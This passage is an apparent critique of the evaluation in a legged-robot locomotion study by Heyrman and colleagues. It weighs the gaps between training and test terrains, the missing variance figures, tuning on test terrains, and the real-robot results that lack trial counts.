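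| Intervals | Uncertainty from trials and from repeated training | None for success or falls |
| Tuning access | Terrains that influenced any choice of design, reward or checkpoint | Design variants compared on the unseen terrains; no separate validation terrains |
| Failures | How often the robot failed, and in what way | Fall rates in simulation, and weaker results on stepped corridor floors |

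The stated ranges let readers check how much the test terrains differ from the training terrains. The test gaps measured 35 centimetres, well beyond the training gaps. The rough ground varied by 5 to 15 centimetres in the test and by up to 10 in training, so part of that test may have repeated training conditions.

It is hard to judge whether covering 77.7% of the commanded distance on gaps is good without a specialist controller for comparison. Heyrman and colleagues say that 100% is not realistic, because no robot follows its speed command perfectly. A specialist trained on 35-centimetre gaps would give a realistic ceiling.

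On unseen terrain, the restricted view beat the full map by 2.3 points. That lead could be partly luck, as there is no figure for the variation between the five training runs. The lead on sparse footholds between walls is much firmer, at more than 30 points. A Wilson interval would suit the fall rates, but these scores are shares of a distance, so the spread across the training runs would be more useful for them.

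Comparing design variants on the test terrains probably did little harm here. The chosen version also covered the most distance on the training terrains, so Heyrman and colleagues would have picked it without the test results.

The real robot crossed a 55-centimetre gap and jumped off a 60-centimetre drop, both outside its training range. Without trial counts, we know it can do both but not how often it would fall.

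The evidence supports a narrower claim. In simulation, the restricted view has a clear advantage on sparse footholds between walls and a small, uncertain one across the five unseen terrains.
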